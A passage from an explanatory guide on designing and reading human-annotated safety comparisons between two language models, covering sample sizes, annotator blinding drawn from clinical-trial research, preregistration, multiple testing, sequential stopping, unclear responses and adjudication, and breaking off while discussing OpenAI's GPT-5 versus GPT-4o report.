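| Younger annotators | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
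| 20% | 12.0% | 6.8% | 5.2 points |
| 50% | 15.0% | 8.0% | 7.0 points |
| 80% | 18.0% | 9.2% | 8.8 points |

Which of these differences is correct depends on whose judgement the developer wants the rate to represent. To represent the product's users, the developer can recruit annotators in the same proportions as users, or weight each group's labels as in stratified sampling. Demographic groups explain only part of the variation, though, so even a balanced pool of ten people is a small sample. Movva and colleagues measured how closely each rater's labels followed GPT-4's, and found that raters of the same race and gender often varied as much as the whole pool.

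### Spending 600 labels

Suppose a developer can pay for 600 labels, 300 per model. The intervals below assume that the estimated difference is 7 points, that *L* is 5 points and that kappa is 0.5:

| Responses per model | Labels per response | Annotators | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 30 | 1.6 to 12.4 |
| 300 | 1 | 3 | −0.6 to 14.6 |
| 100 | 3 | 30 | −0.4 to 14.4 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | −2.1 to 16.1 |
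| 30 | 10 | 30 | −5.0 to 19.0 |

The best plan is to label each response once and spread the work over many people. Each of 30 annotators could label both models' responses to ten prompts, which also keeps the advantages of a paired comparison. The familiar design, in which three people label everything, does much worse, and using the advised ten raters per item would do worst.

Annotators also cost money to recruit and train. If preparing one person costs as much as 10 labels and the money comes from the same budget, the best split is about 12 annotators and 240 responses per model, which gives an interval of 0.7 to 13.3 points. Thirty annotators would leave money for only 150 responses per model. When training is expensive, as it is for experts in biology or medicine, it makes sense to use fewer annotators, but the interval should still account for variation between them.

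Agreement between annotators can't be measured if each response gets only one label. Labelling 270 responses per model and giving 30 of them a second label makes this possible with little loss of precision. With 30 annotators, the interval widens from 5.4 to 5.6 points on either side.

The table ignores that repeated labels can also correct mistakes. Suppose annotators have a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.95, independent errors and no systematic bias, and the true unsafe rates are 15% and 8%. One label on each of 300 responses per model gives 47% power, while a majority vote of three labels on each of 100 responses per model gives 29%. The two plans are about equally good when the true rates are 4% and 2%. At lower rates, the majority vote is better because most "unsafe" labels are false alarms, and the vote removes most of them.

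The developer can use fewer labels per response by having one annotator label each response and getting two more opinions only on those the first annotator calls unsafe. With true rates of 15% and 8%, 600 labels then cover about 235 responses per model and give 52% power, slightly more than single labels give. The extra opinions do not catch unsafe responses that the first annotator missed, and the developer has to apply the same rule to both models.

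## Does it matter if annotators know the model?

If all the annotators know which responses came from the new model and have heard that it is safer, they may all judge it too favorably, and hiring more people with the same information will not correct the error. Clinical researchers call this observer bias.

If a response gives the maximum dose of a painkiller and ends with a warning, an annotator who expects the new model to be careful may accept the warning as sufficient from that model but dismiss it as an afterthought from the old one. An annotator who helped train the new model, or whose employer wants to release it, has a reason to prefer the label "safe" for its responses, perhaps without noticing. Annotators may also check one model's responses more thoroughly. If they reread the new model's apparently unsafe responses looking for reasons to call them safe, but accept their first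 impression of the old model's, they correct mistaken "unsafe" labels only for the new model.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction, for example if the annotators distrust a model that was released in a hurry. In either case, the labelling errors differ between the models.

### Blinding, random assignment and hidden hypotheses

Blinding means keeping annotators from knowing which model produced a response. It addresses a different source of bias from random assignment. In a drug trial, randomly assigning patients to the new drug makes the two groups similar at the start. The nearest equivalent here is to give both models the same prompts, or random samples from the same source. This makes the comparison fair until the responses reach the annotators, but it doesn't affect how the annotators read them.

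*Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) also distinguishes blinding from allocation concealment, which keeps researchers and participants from knowing upcoming group assignments. A developer can do something similar by fixing the list of prompts before anyone knows which model will answer each one.

Researchers can also hide the hypothesis. In *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back possible?*, Muñoz Laguna, Nyantakyi and colleagues (2024) told participants that the study was about the effect of manual therapy on back function, when they wanted to know whether participants could tell the therapy from a light-touch control. Hiding the hypothesis is a poor substitute for blinding, because annotators who see the models' names can form their own expectations. Annotators who know the hypothesis but not the names cannot favour either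 model unless they recognise its style.

### The same patients, judged twice

The most direct clinical evidence comes from trials in which some assessors knew who had received the new treatment, others did not, and both groups judged the same patients. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) analysed 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. The outcomes were yes-or-no judgements and mostly subjective, such as whether a wound had healed, so they are fairly similar to safety labels.

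For each trial, they calculated the odds ratio for treatment failure from each set of judgements and divided the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one. A result below 1 means the unblinded assessors made the new treatment look better than the blinded assessors did. The pooled ratio was 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.96. Ratios for individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. In a trial comparing an oral drug with its intravenous version, the unblinded assessors probably favoured the older, intravenous treatment.

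Unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treatment groups. They were generous to both, although one might expect them to be harsh on the control groups.

Reclassifying a median of only 3% of the patients in each trial would have removed this bias. In a well-known multiple sclerosis trial, one treatment had a significant effect at some time points, but only according to the unblinded neurologists. Reclassifying two of the 140 patients would have removed the bias there. High agreement between blinded and unblinded assessors is therefore little reassurance. In the 12 trials with the necessary data, they agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and they disagreed more often about patients in the treatment groups.

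Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues later extended this work to 66 trials with 9,451 patients and found a pooled ratio of 0.71. The bias was smaller than in the first review but in the same direction.

### Blinded trials against unblinded ones

Researchers can also compare trials that blinded their assessors with trials of similar treatments that did not. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as MetaBLIND, is the largest study to separate the effects of blinding different people. It covers 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, which pool the results of trials on one question. For subjective outcomes judged by an observer, 397 trials gave a ratio of 1.01 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.18), so trials with unblinded assessors did not show larger benefits on average.

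Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies of both kinds. For yes-or-no outcomes, comparisons within the same trials gave a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92), and comparisons between trials gave 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96). They rated the certainty of the first result as moderate and the second as low. They also report an adjusted between-trial ratio of 1.04, but it comes from a single study with the same 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials as MetaBLIND, so it is almost certainly MetaBLIND's own result and not independent support for it.

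Cancer trials provide another test because doctors who know the treatment often judge the same scans as a central panel. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared the two sets of judgements in 114 published reports. The local doctors slightly exaggerated the benefit when judging how long patients lived without their cancer progressing (a ratio of 0.95), but not when judging whether tumours had responded (1.00). Cancer trials usually apply standard written criteria to scans, which may leave less room for expectations to affect judgements. However, only 72 of the 114 reports said that the central reviewers were blinded. Many other trials used both kinds of assessor but published results from only one, so the largest disagreements may be missing.

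### Why the two designs disagree

In *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016) call both within-trial and between-trial comparisons matched. A within-trial comparison holds the patients, the treatment and the outcome constant, while a between-trial comparison holds only the clinical question constant, so the trials can differ in many other ways. In MetaBLIND, for example, the odds that a trial had properly concealed its allocation were three times as high if it had blinded its assessors.

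Moustgaard and colleagues point out that this kind of confounding should make blinding look more important than it is, so it cannot easily explain their null result. The result could instead reflect misclassified trials, since the team had to infer the blinding of many trials from brief descriptions, and mistakes would shrink the measured difference between blinded and unblinded trials. Researchers may also skip blinding when they see little risk of bias, in which case the unblinded trials would be those that needed it least.

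The within-trial evidence has problems too. Some blinded assessors judged photographs while their unblinded colleagues examined the patients, and sometimes the two groups had different professions. Trials that use both kinds of assessor are unusual, and their researchers may have already been worried about bias.

Asbjørn Hróbjartsson worked on both studies and on the later update, so the two results do not represent rival camps. The 2012 and MetaBLIND intervals overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so a modest average bias is compatible with both. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend that trials use blinding.

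The within-trial comparison is more relevant to annotators, because the question is whether the same response would get a different label if its source were hidden. The evidence that a lack of blinding can change judgements is convincing, but the average size of the effect is much less certain, and an average is a poor guide to the effect on a particular team. Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against using their pooled ratio as a correction factor, because assessors' expectations vary unpredictably from trial to trial.

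### What would be left of the 7 points?

Even a moderate bias matters. If two models both have a true unsafe rate of 10%, their odds of an unsafe response are 0.111. Multiplying the new model's odds by 0.64 gives 0.071, which is a rate of 6.6%. The annotators would report unsafe rates of 10% and 6.6% for two equally safe models.

Dividing the running example's odds ratio of 0.49 by 0.64 gives 0.77. If the old model's rate stays at 15%, the new model's rate becomes 12%, leaving only 3 points of the original 7-point difference. The table repeats this calculation for the other estimates.

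| Evidence | Comparison | Ratio (95% interval) | Difference left after removing the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Within 21 trials | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) | 3.0 points (−1.8 to 6.7) |
| Salazar and colleagues | Within 66 trials | 0.71 | 4.1 points |
| Pitre and colleagues | Within 83 trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) | 5.8 points (5.3 to 6.4) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Between 1,579 trials | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) | 5.4 points (4.1 to 6.7) |
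| Moustgaard and colleagues | Between 397 trials | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) | 7.1 points (5.8 to 8.1) |

The ranges in the last column reflect only the uncertainty about the bias. The chance error in the original 7 points comes on top.

Applying any of these figures to safety labels is an assumption. Most of the 21 trials in the first row tested surgery or another procedure, and a surgeon may care more about an operation than a hired annotator does about a model. Annotators can also reread a response as often as they like. But a developer's own staff may have a great deal at stake in a release. Judging by the table, a bias of a plausible size clearly could matter. Annotators would turn a 12% unsafe rate into 8% by labeling just 8 of the new model's 24 unsafe responses as safe, which is 2% of all 400 labels.

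### Testing the effect of a name

A developer can measure the bias by attaching a model name to each response at random, whichever model wrote it. The responses marked "new model" are then, on average, as safe as those marked "old model", so a difference in how often annotators label them unsafe shows the effect of the name. Annotators have to use the same safety labels as in the real comparison, rather than rate how much they like or trust each response, because people can distrust a model and still label its responses accurately.

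Detecting a false difference of 10% against 6.6% with 80% power would take about 1,060 labels under each name. Showing each response to one annotator under the first name and to another under the second would make the comparison paired, so it would need fewer labels. The test deceives the annotators, so the developer should tell them afterwards. The developer should also keep these labels out of the main comparison.

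To test this without deception, a developer can show the models' true names to some annotators and no names to others, then compare the gap between the models' unsafe rates in the two groups. But an estimate of the difference between two differences is very imprecise. Detecting a fall in the gap from 7 percentage points to 3 would take more than 2,000 labels per model in each group.

Checking for bias in this way therefore takes far more work than preventing it. In some clinical trials, researchers blind the assessment of a small subsample and use the result to defend the unblinded assessments of everyone else. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against this because such checks have too little power.

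### How to blind text

Monaghan and colleagues say a good blinding method must hide the relevant information without making the outcome harder to judge. Surgical researchers have used dressings large enough to cover every possible incision. In one study cited by Hróbjartsson and colleagues, researchers digitally altered X-rays of hip fractures to hide the type of implant, and surgeons' ratings remained reliable.

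For responses from language models, a reasonable procedure is to:

- remove model names, company names, version numbers and revealing file names, including places where a model introduces itself;
- display all responses in the same font and layout, without decorative headings, bold type or emojis;
- give each response a random code and mix both models' responses in random order, with the two answers to any one prompt well apart;
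- have someone who does no labelling keep the list that links codes to models until the labels are final.

If an annotator receives all the new model's responses in one batch, recognising one is enough to identify the rest. Random order prevents this, and it also keeps changes in the annotators' standards over time from affecting one model more than the other.

Removing formatting can change the meaning of a response. A warning in bold at the top may protect a user better than the same words in plain type at the end, so the developer should keep any formatting that affects safety. Having another language model paraphrase every response is a bad idea, even though it would hide style more thoroughly, because the paraphrase might drop a warning or soften a dangerous instruction. The annotators would then be judging text that neither of the models being compared wrote.

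Annotators from outside the development team are easier to blind and usually have less stake in the result. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) examined 125 trials in which at least some of the people involved knew which treatment patients received. Of these, 26% reported blinding the assessment of the main outcome. The share was 71% when the assessors had no other involvement with the patients, but 24% when they were the patients' doctors or carers. A small developer that has to use its own staff can still hide the source of each response from them, as Kumar and colleagues did when they checked their judge.

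Anyone else whose decisions can change a label should be blinded too. This includes anyone who answers annotators' questions about the guidelines, resolves disagreements or decides which broken or incomplete responses to exclude. An analyst can work with the placeholder names "model A" and "model B" until those decisions are final.

Blinding only a second reviewer is not enough if that reviewer sees only the responses that an unblinded annotator called unsafe. The reviewer can overturn false alarms but never sees the unsafe responses that the first annotator called safe. In the clinical trials, most of the bias came from similar missed failures. This is partly why Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials with such review committees from their analysis.

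### When the style gives the model away

Even after this preparation, annotators may recognise a model by its writing. One model may begin every refusal with the same apology, while another offers three alternatives. Length, repeated phrases and the placement of warnings can be just as distinctive. Annotators will probably notice these patterns after reading hundreds of responses, even if they couldn't at first.

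Recognising which model wrote a plain refusal does little direct harm, because nearly everyone will label the refusal safe either way. The danger is that annotators learn a model's habits from its refusals and then recognise its borderline responses. To reduce this risk, a developer can replace complete refusals from both models with one standard sentence. Refusals that also include some help must stay as they are, because annotators need to judge the help.

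To find out how well blinding worked, researchers often ask people to guess the source. Heejung Bang's blinding index, widely used in clinical trials, summarises the guesses separately for each group. For the responses from one model, it is

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses)/(correct guesses + wrong guesses + "don't know" answers)

The index runs from −1, when every guess is wrong, to 1, when every guess is correct. Random guessing gives about 0. The standard error is approximately √[(share correct + share wrong − index²)/*n*], where *n* is the number of answers.

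Suppose people guess the source of the new model's 200 responses and get 90 right and 50 wrong, with 60 "don't know" answers. The index is 40/200, or 0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.31. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues counted values between −0.2 and 0.2 as adequate blinding, so this result would just pass. That conventional range is too wide for a comparison this close, because people identified the source of about 40 responses beyond chance, and changing 8 labels would remove more than half of the difference in the running example.

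Their own trial shows the problem with small samples. The index for the 13 participants in the control group was 0.08, which looks adequate, but its interval ran from −0.37 to 0.53. One of the three assessors answered "don't know" every time, which left that assessor's index undefined because Bang's original formula divides by the number of guesses. The simplified formula above would give 0.

### Why guesses can mislead

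Guesses often reflect what people think of the treatments instead of what they know about the source. Suppose the annotators in the running example have no idea which model wrote any response, but believe that the new model is safer. They guess "new" for every response they labelled safe and "old" for every response they labelled unsafe:

| | Correct guesses | Wrong guesses | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
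| New model | 184 | 16 | 0.84 |
| Old model | 30 | 170 | −0.70 |

The index for the new model, taken alone, suggests that blinding failed completely, but the strongly negative index for the old model shows that the annotators mostly guessed "new" regardless of the model. Adding the two indices cancels most of this tendency, but the sum is still 0.14 instead of 0 because the new model received more safe labels. A safer model can therefore make blinding look worse than it was.

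Calculating the indices separately for responses labelled safe and those labelled unsafe removes this effect. Among the safe responses here, the index is 1 for the new model and −1 for the old one, so they sum to 0. If the annotators could recognise the new model's style, the sum would be above 0 even among responses with the same label.

Monaghan and colleagues report that CONSORT, the main reporting standard for clinical trials, stopped recommending tests of blinding in 2010 because of such problems. Text allows a better test than most trials do. The developer can recruit people from the same pool as the annotators, show them the same responses and ask them only to guess the source. Labelling cannot influence their guesses, because they do none, and the real annotators do not learn that the developer is interested in whether they recognise the models. The people guessing should read as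 many responses as an annotator does, because recognition improves with practice. Their guesses on borderline responses matter most.

A high index shows that annotators could have favoured one model, not that they did. Someone who can sort the responses into two styles may not know which style belongs to the new model, or may not care. A low index is also weaker evidence than it seems if most annotators answered "don't know" to avoid committing themselves. Monaghan and colleagues warn that no analysis can reliably remove the bias afterwards, so if annotators can identify the models, the developer should publish both indices with their intervals and say what the annotators knew about the models.

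## What must be fixed before labelling begins?

Blinding protects the labels until someone matches them to the models. After that, the developer can see which model each remaining decision favours. These decisions include whether rude answers count as unsafe, what to do with responses that nobody could classify, and whether to pay for another hundred labels. A developer who makes several of them after seeing the results can find a difference between two equally safe models without being dishonest.

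Clinical researchers guard against this with a protocol, a plan they write and date before the trial starts. The main statistical rules are in FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), which ICH drew up for regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States, and in ICH's later addendum on estimands. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* lists what a protocol should contain, and the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) does the same for the published report.

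### One definition, one comparison, one test

Suppose annotators rate harm from 1 to 5, and the developer has not decided whether "unsafe" starts at 3 or at 4. If the two models are equally safe, a test at either cut-off has a 5% chance of finding a significant difference. If the two results have a correlation of 0.5, trying both cut-offs and reporting the better result raises that chance to about 9%. The FDA therefore wants researchers to define cut-offs in advance. It also says that redefining the main outcome after unblinding "will almost always be unacceptable", because the resulting bias is hard to assess.

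Researchers have similar freedom in choosing a test. If the new model in the running example had 17 unsafe responses instead of 16, Fisher's two-sided p-value would be about 0.06. A one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, would halve it to 0.03. The FDA prefers a threshold of 0.025 for one-sided tests, which would remove the advantage of switching.

Exclusions can matter even more. Suppose the new model gave 20 unsafe responses out of 200, so that the difference was 5 points with an interval from −1.5 to 11.5. The developer rereads those 20, decides that four of the prompts were badly written and drops the new model's responses to them. The new rate becomes 16/196, and the difference is now 6.8 points with an interval from 0.6 to 13.1. FDA accepts that researchers can exclude ineligible patients without bias only if they

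- measured the criterion before assigning treatments,
- can detect violations objectively,
- examine everyone equally closely, and
- exclude every violation they find.

For prompts, this means checking the whole list without seeing any labels and removing each faulty prompt for both models.

### Ten chances to find a difference

Developers often divide safety into categories such as violence, self-harm and medical advice. If two models are equally safe in ten categories, and the ten tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. For example, a fall from 9 unsafe medical responses to 1, with 200 labels per model, has a p-value of 0.02. That is weak evidence if the developer picked medical advice because it had the most favourable result of the ten categories.

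The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each category's p-value has to be 0.005 or lower. The chance of any false positive is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. However, the correction also reduces power. With 200 labels per model, the power to detect a fall from 15% to 8% drops from 60% to 27%, and reaching 80% power takes about 546 labels per model instead of 322.

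Sture Holm's 1979 correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer differences. The developer sorts the ten p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Suppose the four smallest are 0.003, 0.0054, 0.006 and 0.02. Under Bonferroni's correction, only 0.003 is significant. Under Holm's, the first three are significant, because 0.0054 is below 0.05/9 and 0.006 is below 0.05/8. The developer stops at 0.02, which is above 0.05/7.

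To see why this is safe, suppose that four of the ten categories have no real difference. When the procedure first reaches one of those four, it has accepted at most six others, so the threshold is at most 0.05/4. That is the Bonferroni threshold for four tests, which limits the chance of any false positive among them to 5%.

It is often better to choose a claim that needs no correction for multiple tests. FDA says that a trial should generally have one primary variable, and that researchers can combine several measurements into one by a rule fixed in advance. "Unsafe in any category" is such a rule. A claim that the new model is better in all ten categories also needs no correction, because every test has to succeed. But if the categories are independent and each test has 80% power, the chance that all ten succeed is only 11%.

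### Stopping when the result looks good

If a developer checks the results after every 40 labels per model, up to five times, and stops at the first significant difference, the risk of a false positive when the models are equally safe is about 14%, rather than the 5% for a single check. With ten equally spaced checks it is 19%, and with twenty it is 25%.

A developer who uses a uniform prior, and stops labelling once the probability that one model is safer passes 97.5%, will declare a difference between identical models about as often as someone who repeats the ordinary significance test. Some Bayesians argue that the evidence in a set of labels does not depend on why the developer stopped collecting them, and that holds for someone who believes the prior.

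Group-sequential designs allow several looks while keeping the total risk at 5%. Stuart Pocock's version, from 1977, applies the same stricter threshold at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's, from 1979, makes early stopping very hard and leaves the last threshold close to 0.05. For five looks, the p-value has to fall below these values:

| Labels per model | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
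|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 80 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 120 | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
| 160 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 200 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

If the running example were the last of five planned looks, its p-value of about 0.03 would pass under O'Brien–Fleming and fail under Pocock.

A single analysis with 80% power needs 322 labels per model. Pocock's design may need up to 396 but averages about 257 if the true rates are 15% and 8%. O'Brien and Fleming's design needs at most 331 and averages about 263, so it saves nearly as many labels on average and has a much lower maximum. Stopping early also exaggerates the observed difference. To stop after 40 labels per model under Pocock's rule, the developer would have to observe a difference of about 17 points, when the true difference is 7.

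Confidence sequences let the developer check the results after every label, with no planned end. In 95% of studies, every interval in the sequence contains the true difference, so the developer can stop at any time. The intervals must be wider to allow this. A common version extends at least 3.03 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96, which gives −2.6 to 16.6 points in the running example. Reaching 80% power takes roughly 600 labels per model, nearly twice as many as a single analysis needs. Confidence sequences suit continuous monitoring of a product better than one batch of a few hundred labels.

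FDA says that most trials should run to their planned size, and that staff should learn only whether the trial continues, because knowing interim results can change how they behave. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* covers who will see interim results and who will decide whether to stop the trial. An annotation manager who knows that the new model is slightly behind may answer annotators' questions more leniently.

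### Labelling one model after the other

Developers often reuse the labels from the old model's release and pay only to label the new model's responses. Between the two rounds, annotators leave, the guidelines change, and those who stay get used to shocking material. If the share of the same responses labelled unsafe would now be 6 percentage points lower, this drift adds 6 points to the apparent improvement. Nobody can separate the drift from a real improvement afterwards, because the two models were labelled in different periods.

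Randomly interleaving the two models' responses, which also helps with blinding, solves the problem because any change then affects about the same share of each model's responses. With 400 responses, a typical imbalance is 105 from the old model and 95 from the new one in the first half. A 6-point change halfway through would then distort the difference between the models by only 0.3 points.

Randomising in blocks removes most of the remaining imbalance between the models. A block of eight, for example, contains four responses from each model in random order. The FDA recommends blocks when the people entering a trial may change over time, and advises keeping the block length secret so that staff cannot predict the next assignment. Blocks also keep the number of responses from each model nearly equal at every interim look.

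Control items are responses that annotators label again at intervals, without knowing that they are repeats. They can reveal large drifts but are too imprecise to correct small ones. If 10% of labels change between rounds through ordinary inconsistency, the change in the unsafe rate on 50 control items has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Adjusting the running example by this change would widen its interval to roughly −3.8 to 17.8 points. A developer with old labels would do better to have all 200 old responses labelled again, mixed with the new ones.

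### Responses that nobody can classify

Suppose that 10 of each model's 200 responses were unclear, perhaps because the text broke off or the annotators lacked the expertise to judge it. Of the other 190, the old model has 30 unsafe and 160 safe responses, and the new model has 16 unsafe and 174 safe.

| Treatment of unclear responses | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safe | 15.0% | 8.0% | 7.0 points |
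| All unsafe | 20.0% | 13.0% | 7.0 points |
| Left out | 15.8% | 8.4% | 7.4 points |
| Old model's safe, new model's unsafe | 15.0% | 13.0% | 2.0 points |
| Old model's unsafe, new model's safe | 20.0% | 8.0% | 12.0 points |

The three usual methods all give a difference of about 7 points, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Depending on the true labels of the unclear responses, the difference could be anywhere from 2 to 12 points before sampling error, and from −4.8 to 18.7 points with it. The extremes are unlikely, but the new model's unclear responses may well differ from the old model's, for instance if the new model hedges more.

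FDA accepts that no method of handling missing values works everywhere, so it asks researchers to choose one in advance and check how much the result depends on it. ICH mentions a tipping-point analysis, which finds how far an assumption must shift before the conclusion changes. Here, if all the old model's unclear responses were safe, the difference would become non-significant by the normal approximation if 2 of the new model's 10 were unsafe. If half of the old model's were unsafe, 6 of the new model's would have to be unsafe. Readers can then judge how plausible such a pattern is.

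### Who settles disagreements?

When several annotators label the same response, the developer needs an adjudication rule to turn conflicting labels into one. The table compares three such rules against using a single label. It assumes true rates of 15% and 8%, 200 responses per model, annotators who err independently with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and an expert who is never wrong.

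| Rule | Old model | New model | Difference | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 16.3% | 11.0% | 5.3 points | 34% |
| Majority of three | 14.1% | 7.8% | 6.2 points | 52% |
| Unsafe if any of three says so | 27.0% | 21.1% | 5.9 points | 29% |
| Expert decides when the three disagree | 14.9% | 7.9% | 6.9 points | 59% |

The expert gives the best result and would have to read only about 36 responses per model. Counting a response as unsafe if any annotator flags it triples the labelling and still has less power than using one annotator, because a single false alarm is enough to mark a safe response as unsafe. This rule also makes the measured rate depend on the number of annotators. If two models both have a true unsafe rate of 10%, but five people label the old model's responses and three label the new one's, the measured rates are 30% for the old model and 23% for the new one.

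That ranking reverses when annotators miss most unsafe responses but rarely flag safe ones. If each of three annotators independently catches 21% of unsafe responses, a majority vote catches 11% and the any-vote rule catches 51%. The developer therefore needs a pilot on separate responses to learn which kind of error dominates, and should choose the rule before collecting the main labels.

Many teams save money by having the expert review only the unsafe labels. This removes the false alarms but not the misses, so true rates of 15% and 8% are measured as 12% and 6.4%. The relative reduction is still 47%, provided annotators miss the same share of both models' unsafe responses. The comparison is much less accurate if the team reviews only the new model's unsafe labels, perhaps because those are holding up the release. If both models had a true rate of 10%, the new model would then appear to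 have a rate of 8% and the other 12.5%. As with an automated judge's verdicts, the expert should also review a random sample of the safe labels for both models.

### What adjudicators found in medical answers

A catch rate of 21% is realistic. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied factual errors in chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers labelled the answers section by section. Of the 1,741 sections that several people labelled, they disagreed about 402 and unanimously found an error in only 6.

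Cecil and Freedman also asked GPT-5 to look for errors, then sent 834 sections, most of them disputed, to adjudicators. Some adjudicators were medical experts, and others were fact-checkers who had to find published evidence. Based on the experts' decisions, an individual annotator had caught 21% of the errors and GPT-5 had caught 71%. Based on the fact-checkers' decisions, the figures were 20% and 80%.

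These decisions also changed how accurate the automated judge appeared. Only 2% of the errors GPT-5 reported were real according to the labels on which all the annotators agreed, but 90% were real according to either group of adjudicators. A developer who relied only on the first set of labels would have rejected a useful judge.

The adjudicators' judgements were not definitive either. Two medical experts reviewing the same section agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers 67% of the time. In 12% of their judgements, the experts said they needed to do more research first.

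The catch rates may be too high or too low. The adjudicators saw only sections that an annotator or GPT-5 had flagged, plus 35 unflagged sections in which the researchers had tried to plant an error, so any other errors that everyone missed still count as correct text. The adjudicators also read the comments claiming an error before making their final decision, and Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a persuasive but mistaken comment could have swayed them. GPT-5's figures are inflated because it helped choose what the adjudicators saw. New GPT-5 runs that had not helped choose the sections did worse, though they still caught far more errors than an individual annotator.

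A similar pattern appeared in MedExpert, an existing data set of medical answers. Adjudicators found errors in 78% of the sections that GPT-5 flagged and the original annotators had passed, although some of these errors were arguably outside what the original annotators had been asked to find. Small factual errors in long answers are probably harder to spot than most unsafe responses. Still, if annotators caught only 21% of the cases of a subtle harm in both models and raised no false alarms, a true difference of 7 points would be measured as about 1.5 points.

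### Does writing the plan down help?

Preregistration means depositing the dated plan where others can later compare it with the report. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. A significant benefit was found in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things changed over those decades, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but the drop is what we would expect if researchers had been choosing favourable outcomes.

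The evidence for reporting checklists is weaker. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials, in which 25 of 27 checklist items were reported more completely in journals that endorsed CONSORT. They note that this does not prove endorsement caused the difference. More complete reporting also does not necessarily mean the results are more accurate.

Developers who test their own models have a stake in the outcome. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* describes a study of 190 trials in which the odds of a positive result were 3.2 times as high (95% interval 1.7 to 6.1) when authors had financial ties. This association may not be causal, since companies may also fund the more promising treatments. But it gives developers a good reason to want proof that they chose their analysis before seeing the results.

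The usual objection is that all this suits drugs, which take years to test, and not models that change every few weeks. By the time a protocol is ready, there may be a new version, a new kind of attack or a flaw in the guidelines. The objection has some force against a hundred-page protocol, but a plan for the running example fits in a table, and the developer can reuse most of it for the next release:

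| Decision | Entry in the plan | Matching SPIRIT item |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | "Unsafe" in any category, under a dated version of the guidelines | Outcomes |
| Main analysis | Both models answer 200 prompts; paired 95% interval and two-sided mid-p McNemar test | Statistical methods |
| Other results | Ten harm categories, with Holm's correction | Additional analyses |
| Stopping | One analysis, after all the labels are final | Interim analyses |
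| Order | Random blocks containing both models | Randomisation |
| Unclear responses | Unsafe for both models; extreme cases also reported | Missing data |
| Disagreements | A blinded expert settles split votes and checks a random sample of agreed ones | Data collection |
| Exclusions | Faulty prompts only, removed for both models before unblinding | Who is in each analysis |
| Changes | Date, reason and what the developer knew at the time | Protocol amendments |

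A plan can still change. FDA lets researchers refine the analysis after the data are complete, as long as nobody yet knows who received which treatment. A developer can do the same while the models are identified only as "A" and "B". ICH asks researchers to report whether they planned each analysis in advance, added it while still blinded or added it afterwards. It has also drafted *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a guideline for trials that change in planned ways.

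Unforeseen harms are harder to handle. The developer can report one as an exploratory finding and test it on fresh prompts, but this requires time and more labels. Delaying a release over a suspected danger, however, takes less evidence than announcing that a model is safer. Trial statisticians accept a similar asymmetry, and the FDA notes that the rules for stopping a clinical trial early usually require more evidence of benefit than of harm.

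Secrecy is a more serious weakness than speed. If plans stay in the company's files, a developer could write six for the same comparison and publish only the one that worked. Depositing every plan with an outside body, and releasing them all with the results, would expose this without revealing an unreleased model. It would not fix a bad plan, however. A developer that registers a definition of "unsafe" that leaves out dangerous medical advice can follow its plan exactly and never count that harm.

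## What can be checked in a published comparison?

Most readers never see a developer's plan or labels. They see a short published report, and what they can check depends on the figures in it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is a useful test case because it reports a large improvement on a grave subject. In October 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, updated the chatbot's default model, GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the updated model with an older one, GPT-4o, on difficult conversations:

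| Subject of the conversations | Fall in undesired responses | n |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 677 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 630 |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | 507 |

The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of responses. OpenAI also published the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the document that describes the model's safety tests. The addendum contains automated scores but no clinicians' labels.

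### What OpenAI left out

A reader who wants to recalculate the clinicians' result needs several figures that neither document gives:

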